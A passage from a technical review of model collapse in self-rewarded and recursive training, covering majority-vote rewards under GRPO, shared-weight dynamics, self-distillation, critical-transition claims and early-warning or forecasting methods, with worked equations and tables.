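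GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this threshold. The majority rewards in such a group have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division raises the leader's reward from 1 to 3.02. If the bonus is added only after the division, c must exceed 1.55 to outweigh the scaled reward. For a policy that has not yet collapsed, the threshold is slightly lower, about 1.38.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on about half. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95 per cent of the samples gave the same answer. When they applied a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division, at most 2 per cent of the counted problems collapsed in any of six runs. When they applied the same bonus after the division, between 62 and 77 per cent did. In further runs, the threshold for c was between 0.45 and 0.6 before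 the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, as predicted.

| Average result (per cent) | Before training | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6 before division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed | 0 | 72.5 | 0.6 |
| Pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| Majority answer correct | 53.7 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Pass@32 | 81.6 | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Best of 32, as chosen by a separate model | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

Training without the bonus raised pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, by 13 points. But the majority answer was correct no more often than before, so the gain came from the model giving that answer more consistently. Pass@32 fell by 25 points. The bonus prevented much of that loss but also prevented nearly all the gain in pass@1.

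Neither trained model did as well as the original when a separate reward model picked the best of 32 answers. A developer who can check answers afterward might therefore do better without this training. However, these problems are an unfavourable case because they deliberately include a high share where the majority answer is wrong. Shafayat and colleagues found large gains on problems outside the training set.

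### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

The single-question theory explains why a model settles on one answer to each question, but not why it would give the same answer to all of them. The number of training questions seems to matter. He et al. found that self-rewarded training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward consistently rose as accuracy fell. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the weights that questions share.

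Ding's model has N questions, each with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If the first answer to a question has probability p, training changes its log-odds at an average rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This rate is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.096 when p = 0.79, and then falls. Each question has its own parameter, which receives 1/N of the training signal. All questions also depend on one shared parameter, such as a general bias toward a particular answer, which receives the signal from every question.

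Suppose half the questions favour the first answer with probability 0.62 and the other half favour the second equally strongly. Their pulls on the shared parameter are 0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If sampling noise then raises the log-odds of the first answer by 0.1 on every question, the pulls become 0.067 and −0.047, so the shared parameter moves further toward the first answer. This amplification lasts until the probability of the favoured answer on a typical question passes 0.79, because beyond that point greater confidence weakens the pull.

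The outcome depends on which process is faster. More questions slow down each question's own progress toward certainty, because each receives a smaller share of the signal. They do not slow down the shared parameter, which therefore has more time to amplify the noise. In Ding's simulations, collapse onto a single answer became likely once N exceeded about

2.6 / (λ² ln(0.096/F₀)),

where λ is the strength of the sharing and F₀ is the initial value of F for the favoured answer. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulations put the threshold at 536. If the model starts less certain, at 0.55, the formula gives about 190. Models that started above 0.79 on every question never collapsed.

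Ding then trained small transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Standard transformers collapsed more often with more training questions and at higher sampling temperatures. Ding also built a version that takes its output for each question and subtracts its output for the same question with the halves swapped, which cancels any bias common to all questions. That version never collapsed, but adding a shared bias made it collapse again. This is good evidence that a shared direction in the weights caused the collapse in these networks.

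Predicting the outcome in advance was harder. A simulation based on measurements of the network before any reinforcement learning was right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

Ding also tried a bonus for variety in the answers across a batch. The transformer stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers stayed balanced and confident while following some pattern unrelated to the task. A balanced mix of answers therefore does not show that a model is still solving the problems.

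The theory fits several of the other results. In Hwang and Hwang's experiment, the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions mostly converged on the same letter, as expected with shared weights. Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem. The easiest third of DAPO still contains about 5,800 problems, far more than 512, but the model was already fairly certain of its answers to them. This is consistent with Ding's formula, in which certainty raises the threshold.

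### Confidence, paraphrases and masked answers

A model can also be rewarded for confidence without any vote. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three such rewards: low token entropy, a high average log-probability for the whole answer, and self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. All three lower policy entropy.

For a single choice, the second reward for an answer is ln p. A small natural-gradient step of size η then multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 1 + η. This is the same update as in the toy loop with k slightly above 1. By the covariance law, entropy falls in proportion to the variance of ln p, so it keeps falling until all remaining answers are equally likely or only one is left.

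Zhang and colleagues trained three general-purpose base models from the Qwen family on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following the required answer format, and reasoning improved only slightly. As training continued, the models less often used words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument. Models already tuned to follow instructions began with lower entropy and improved little or got worse. A mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, was an exception and kept improving throughout the runs.

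Another method, Co-rewarding, makes the vote harder to game by taking it across paraphrases of the same question, so an answer that depends on the exact wording earns less. But a model that answers 1 to everything still agrees with itself on every paraphrase and earns the highest reward.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, compared Co-rewarding with a method that changes the update instead. Their method rewards each sample by the share of the group that gives the same answer, but it excludes the answer tokens themselves from the update. Training can then make an answer more common only by changing the reasoning that leads to it. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability:

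| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Co-rewarding | Masked answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Co-rewarding clearly beat plain voting on only one of the three models. For methods that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint, so the table compares peak results and doesn't show the collapse. During training with the voting methods, the number of different final answers per batch fell rapidly just as accuracy dropped, until the model gave the same answer in every batch. Training with masked answers stayed stable on all three models.

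In Ding's terms, masking blocks the most direct shared route to agreement, a general bias toward one answer token. But training still favors whichever answer is already most common, so reasoning that leads to a popular mistake gets more reward than reasoning that leads to a rarer correct answer.

### When a model learns from its own correct answers

Checking answers externally does not remove every bias that comes from a model training on its own outputs. In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from a version of itself, the teacher, that is given extra information. In a common form, this information is a demonstration, which is one of the model's own answers that an external check has found correct.

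Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out what this rewards. With a fixed teacher, a fixed set of demonstrations and a KL penalty of weight β toward the original model π₀, the best policy for answers y is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(E[i] / (1 + β)), where i = ln(π₀(y | demonstration) / π₀(y)).

The quantity i measures how much more likely the answer becomes given the demonstration, and E averages i over demonstrations. Training can therefore boost the probabilities of two equally correct answers by different factors, whereas a plain correctness reward would leave their ratio unchanged.

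Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 per cent of the time and by method B 40 per cent, both correctly. Seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies the odds of using that method by six. If demonstrations occur in the same 60/40 ratio, the average change in the log-odds of method A is (0.6 − 0.4) ln 6, or 0.36. With β = 0, method A's share rises to 68 per cent. If the new policy then supplies both the demonstrations and the teacher, the share grows to 80 per cent in the second round and 92 per cent in the third. An even split between the methods is an unstable equilibrium, as is an even split between two answers under a majority vote.

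In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO with a KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only one at every penalty strength the researchers tried. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which several chains of nodes led to the target, each chain built from one concept such as birds or fruits. The self-distilled model was accurate on single attempts, but additional attempts solved few new problems. Its answers also used fewer different concepts than the GRPO-trained model's.

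The difference mattered most in a test that removed a link from some of the routes, leaving fewer valid paths. The self-distilled model solved none of these problems. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again gave higher accuracy than GRPO on a single attempt, but repeated attempts improved its results much less than GRPO's.

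## Whether collapse is a critical transition

Vock and Meisel make the strongest claim for a link between collapse and criticality. They argue that model collapse is a loss of critical dynamics, and that holding a network at the critical point prevents it. They also call collapse a "critical transition", ecologists' term for an abrupt shift, such as a clear lake turning murky. Ecologists usually model such a shift as a fold bifurcation, which does not require criticality in the physical sense, so the two claims need separate evidence.

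### Forty generations of handwritten digits

The experiment behind the claim used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and generate new ones. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of 20 latent numbers. The program draws each number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder turns the 20 numbers back into an image. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between each image's latent distributions and a standard normal distribution. Because of the KL term, the decoder can generate new images from random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

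The first generation trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each later generation trained for 30 epochs on images that its predecessor had generated from random latent numbers. Vock and Meisel measured λ separately for the decoder and the encoder's two outputs. All three values followed the path described earlier, nearing zero around generations 15 to 25 and turning negative as the images stopped varying. A classifier trained to recognize digits from the autoencoder's reconstructions then scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

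They repeated the experiment with a penalty on the squared distance of each λ from zero. This time λ stayed near zero, the images kept their variety, and the classifier scored 94.7 per cent after 40 generations, even though no fresh images entered the loop. It is harder to tell whether the penalty worked because it kept the network critical.

### What a negative exponent means here

The decoder's λ is ln(Λ)/L, where Λ is the largest factor by which the decoder stretches a small change in the latent numbers and L is the number of layers. A decoder that produces the same image from every input has Λ = 0, so its λ is minus infinity. A strongly negative λ is therefore largely another measurement of the collapse rather than a separate possible cause. The encoder's values would fall for a related reason. Once the training images are all alike, there are no differences for the latent numbers to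 encode, and the KL term pulls them toward the same bell curve for every image.

A linear autoencoder can reproduce the whole sequence. Suppose the images vary along one direction with variance v, and the model assumes a fixed amount of noise s. The best decoder treats that much of the variance as noise and reproduces the rest, v − s, or nothing if v is no larger than s. If each model trains on its predecessor's noise-free images, the variance therefore falls by s in every generation. In this table, v starts at 4 and s is 0.16, values chosen to match the timing in the experiment:

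| Generation | Variance of its images | Stretching factor Λ | ln Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| 19 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

With a single layer, λ equals ln Λ. It starts positive, crosses zero at generation 19 and then drops steeply, because the logarithm falls faster as Λ approaches zero. Nothing happens to the model at the crossing, and its timing depends on the units. Halving the unit of brightness would double every Λ and delay the crossing to generation 24, but the collapse would stay at generation 25. The model has a continuous transition at v = s, where λ is minus infinity rather than zero. The real autoencoder is nonlinear and uses a different reconstruction loss, so this example doesn't establish what happened inside it, but it shows that the observed path of λ could arise without criticality.

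A healthy decoder may even need a positive λ. When a network's inputs come from a standard bell curve, the total variance of its outputs is at most the sum of its average squared stretching over all input directions. For a decoder with 20 latent numbers and no stretching factor above 1, that limit is 20. The pixels of MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a total variance of about 53, so such a decoder with λ = 0 at every input could reproduce at most 38 per cent of that variance.

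The timing also counts against the claim. Vock and Meisel report that the reconstructions got progressively worse over the generations, even while λ was approaching zero. If being close to zero kept the network healthy, quality should have held steady or improved until about generation 20. The untreated loop also did not stay at λ = 0, as a system that tunes itself to criticality would have.

### The missing control

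The penalty grows without limit as the output becomes constant, so it prevents collapse whether or not zero is a special value. A target of λ = 0.2 would also prevent it, as would a floor on the variance of the images, like the variance penalty in VICReg. If criticality matters, a target of zero should outperform both alternatives. If preventing contraction is enough, all three should perform about equally well, though the limit on variance suggests that a positive target might do best.

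Vock and Meisel could reply by pointing to their parameter scans, in which they varied the strength of the penalty on the encoder and on the decoder. Image quality was highest in the runs with λ closest to zero. But the target was zero in every run. Any run whose penalty was too weak to prevent collapse would have had both poor images and a strongly negative λ, so image quality would correlate with closeness to zero even if the best λ were not zero. They compared targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in their digit classifiers, and the same comparison would be easy to make in the autoencoder.

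Their continual-learning experiment provides a better argument, because λ rose too high there and the same penalty restored performance. A variance floor would not have limited this excess sensitivity. A target for λ guards against both collapse and excess sensitivity, and would do so even if the best target were somewhat above zero.

Vock and Meisel also cite an earlier finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that recursive data disrupt the power law by which error usually falls as training sets grow. They say that a shift to subcriticality predicts this disruption, but the loss of rare content predicts it too, because a model cannot learn rare content from more data if the data no longer contain it. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the autoencoder experiment.

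### Slowing down before a fold

Collapse could still be a critical transition in the ecologists' sense. The relevant exponent would then describe how a model recovers over successive updates or generations. The autoencoder measurements do not show whether collapse is such a transition, because they concern how a signal spreads through the model's layers.

The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = μ − x² + noise.

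Here x might be the variety of a model's outputs, and μ some condition that supports it, such as the share of fresh data. When μ is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. They meet and vanish at μ = 0, after which x falls without limit. If x differs from √μ by a small amount y, the right-hand side without the noise is

μ − (√μ + y)² ≈ −2√μ · y,

so disturbances fade at a rate of 2√μ, which drops to zero at the fold. Noise of strength s² adds s² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes variance at twice the recovery rate. The two balance when the variance is s²/(4√μ). For weak noise, the approach to the fold looks like this:

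| μ | Recovery rate | Variance, as a multiple of s² | Correlation between values one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they look for rising variance and rising correlation as early-warning signals.

A run of random kicks can also push x past the unstable equilibrium while μ stays the same. For weak noise, this takes an average time of about

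(π/√μ) · e^(8μ^(3/2)/(3s²)).

With μ = 1, that is about 650 time units for s² = 0.5 and about 135,000 for s² = 0.25. The recovery rate stays at 2, so neither the variance nor the correlation shows a trend before the jump. An observer could estimate how likely a jump is but could not predict when it will happen.

Many recursive loops fit neither description. A fully synthetic loop has no healthy equilibrium, because the model starts to drift or sharpen in the first round. Slowing would matter in a loop where human data hold the model in a healthy state and their share gradually shrinks, as it might on the web. Xie and Hu describe a task-dependent limit on the share of synthetic data in mixed loops, beyond which the model collapses. If that limit is a fold, recovery should slow as the share approaches it.

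Measuring the slowdown would be difficult because a developer may see only a few generations. With 20 generations, an estimated correlation of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the gap between the last two rows of the table. Disturbing a model on purpose and timing its recovery would be more informative.

### A universal law of entropy collapse?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, deny that slowing gives any warning of collapse. In a version revised in March 2026, they argue that generative models, economic institutions and biological populations all lose diversity through the same discontinuous transition. Their rule for the probability p of each of N outputs is

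p′ = (1 − β) p^α/Z + β/N,

where Z is the sum of p^α over all outputs. This is the toy loop for recursive training, with α in place of k and a share β of outside data spread evenly over the outputs. Sampling at temperature T gives α = 1/T.

Each round multiplies a small deviation from the uniform distribution by (1 − β)α. The uniform distribution is therefore stable only if (1 − β)α is below 1, that is, if T exceeds 1 − β. With 50 outputs and β = 0.003, crossing the threshold raises the probability of the most likely output from 2 to 82 per cent and lowers the entropy from 3.91 to 1.18 nats. Truong and Truong found a similar drop in a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50, although its threshold for α was about 15 per cent higher than predicted.

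Truong and Truong's view that slowing doesn't apply conflicts with this equation, because deviations take longer to fade as the product approaches 1. With β = 0.1, the threshold is T = 0.9, and a small deviation halves in about 7 rounds at T = 1, 13 rounds at T = 0.95 and 63 rounds at T = 0.91. They argue that slowing precedes only continuous transitions, but they also accept that it precedes folds, which are discontinuous.

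Their practical warning has more merit. At T = 0.91, an output whose share rises from 2 to about 2.5 per cent keeps growing. In a sample of 1,000 texts, chance alone moves an output's share by about 0.4 percentage points, so sampling noise would soon start the collapse. The model would recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approached the threshold, but it might collapse before anyone could measure the slowing.

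They also call the collapse irreversible, citing a gap of 2.73 nats between the two states. That gap measures how much entropy the model loses, not how far conditions must change to restore it. With 50 outputs and β = 0.1, the collapsed state disappears in a fold once the temperature rises above about 0.955, so under their rule a model that collapsed at T = 0.90 would recover at 0.96.

The claim of universality depends on the outside data favouring no output, but human text favours some outputs over others. Suppose, again with β = 0.1, that the outside data give one output 3 per cent and divide the rest evenly. As the temperature falls, that output's share rises to 7 per cent and then jumps to about 45 per cent, so the uniform state's threshold has become a true fold. If the outside data give it 5 per cent instead, its share rises steeply but never jumps.

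Truong and Truong describe a second class of systems, with linear feedback, that lose diversity continuously. They also assume temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9 when they apply the theory to the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, but the language-model experiment used beam search.

### Alarms tested on training loops

A warning signal can be useful without a theory of critical transitions if it reliably changes before the damage appears. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models recursively on children's stories and tracked the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of texts. The alarm went off when entropy fell below half its starting value. Zhang defined the start of visible collapse as the point when perplexity rose above five times its previous minimum and stayed there. The alarm came first in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

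The lead depends on these thresholds, as Zhang's results for GPT-2 show:

| Generation | Entropy (nats), no real data | Perplexity | Entropy (nats), 10% real data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real data, entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum, the criterion for collapse, in generation 7. If the criterion had been a doubling of perplexity, collapse would also have come in generation 4. With 10 per cent real data, the entropy alarm would have gone off in generation 2, but that model never collapsed and its entropy later recovered. Still, entropy was already falling over the first two generations, while perplexity, the usual measure, improved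 and gave no sign of the change.

Zhang also tested recovery, which comes closer to a test of slowing. From one run on the stories, Zhang took the models of generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 and trained each for 400 steps on data that included 0.5 per cent real text. Perplexity ended at 64, 57, 92 and 124. The later models had more to recover, so they could have ended worse even if all four recovered at the same rate. With 10 per cent real text and 1,600 steps, all four recovered to a perplexity between 37 and 41, which is evidence against irreversibility.

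An automatic controller that used these signals to reduce the model's exposure to synthetic data prevented collapse, with a final perplexity of 11.9. Randomly shuffling the controller's settings gave 11.6, and a constant setting with the same average gave 10.9. The benefit therefore came from the lower exposure, not from responding to the signals.

Generic early-warning signals have done poorly in other feedback systems. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested several on stock-market crashes and on a simulated film recommender that narrowed its suggestions. None met the requirement of raising false alarms in 3 to 7 per cent of normal cases. On the market data, the correlation signal flagged 5 of 38 normal periods but only 1 of 16 crashes.

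The pass mark was strange, however, because it also excluded detectors with too few false alarms. The detector that came closest to passing on the recommender flagged 11 per cent of collapses and 1.4 per cent of normal cases, which is better than chance. Mullett did not run the false-alarm test on generative models.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. A separate, fixed network turns each answer to a set of prompts into 384 numbers. The measure sums the logarithms of the answers' strengths along 384 perpendicular directions, so it drops sharply when the strength along some directions is close to zero. For large collections of answers, *SIGMA* estimates this sum from a sample.

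They trained OPT-125M for 50 generations, each on only the previous generation's text. When every generation started from the original weights, the measure fell by 139 in the first five generations, then fluctuated with no clear trend and ended 151 below its starting value. This means a typical direction lost about a third of its strength. When each generation instead inherited the previous one's weights, the measure ended 1,537 below its starting value, and a typical direction lost 98 per cent of its strength.

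Resetting the weights thus seems to have stopped the contraction early, as if the original model stabilized the loop in place of fresh data. With inherited weights, the measure moved erratically and was down by 656 at generation 11, 266 at generation 16 and 1,223 at generation 20. A single run cannot show whether crossing a threshold caused the later drop. The measure fell before word repetition rose, but Gu and colleagues did not test for false alarms, and they leave prediction to future work.

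*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse in diffusion models as a shift from producing new images to reproducing the training images. It suggests monitoring the entropy of the training set, which it links to a model's ability to produce new images.

### Forecasting collapse one generation at a time

Developers may be able to forecast collapse without any sign of an approaching threshold. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ask how likely a model is to lose the typical members of a rare category within six rounds of training. They count these members as lost if their share of the model's output falls below half their share of the real data. In each round, they train a new model on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are real and the rest come from the previous model.

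The method separates two sources of change. Chance determines how many rare examples enter a training set, and the probability of each count follows from the sampling rule. To learn how a model responds to a given count, the researchers train many models for a single generation. The forecast risk is then

R = a · P⁶ · h,

where a lists the initial probabilities of each count, P gives the probability of moving from one count to another in a single round, and h is the chance that a model trained on a given count falls below the limit.

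The forecasts were fixed before the full loops were run. For nine of the ten types of generative model trained on two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. It was 16.4 points for the tenth, a diffusion model with a standard deterministic sampler called DDIM. Outliers built up in that model over successive rounds, so its response to the same count kept changing, which single-generation tests could not reveal. Changing the sampler cut the error to 4.9 points.

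They also tested image generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare category. With 72 real images per round, the forecast risk was 10.9 per cent and the observed risk 8.9 per cent. Adding noise to the latent numbers used to generate the synthetic images raised the forecast to 34.6 per cent and the observed risk to 35.4 per cent. Counting bags alone would not have revealed what was lost in the noisy loop. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share.

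The forecasts do not use a critical point. The risk changes gradually with the amount of real data, and the 20 per cent boundary that Zhang and colleagues map is a limit they chose, not a threshold in the dynamics. The method requires a new set of single-generation tests for each kind of disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues reused the noise-free tests for the noisy images, the forecast was 8.8 per cent instead of 34.6. A language model would also have far more than one rare category to track, and training it even once for each possible count would take a lot of compute.
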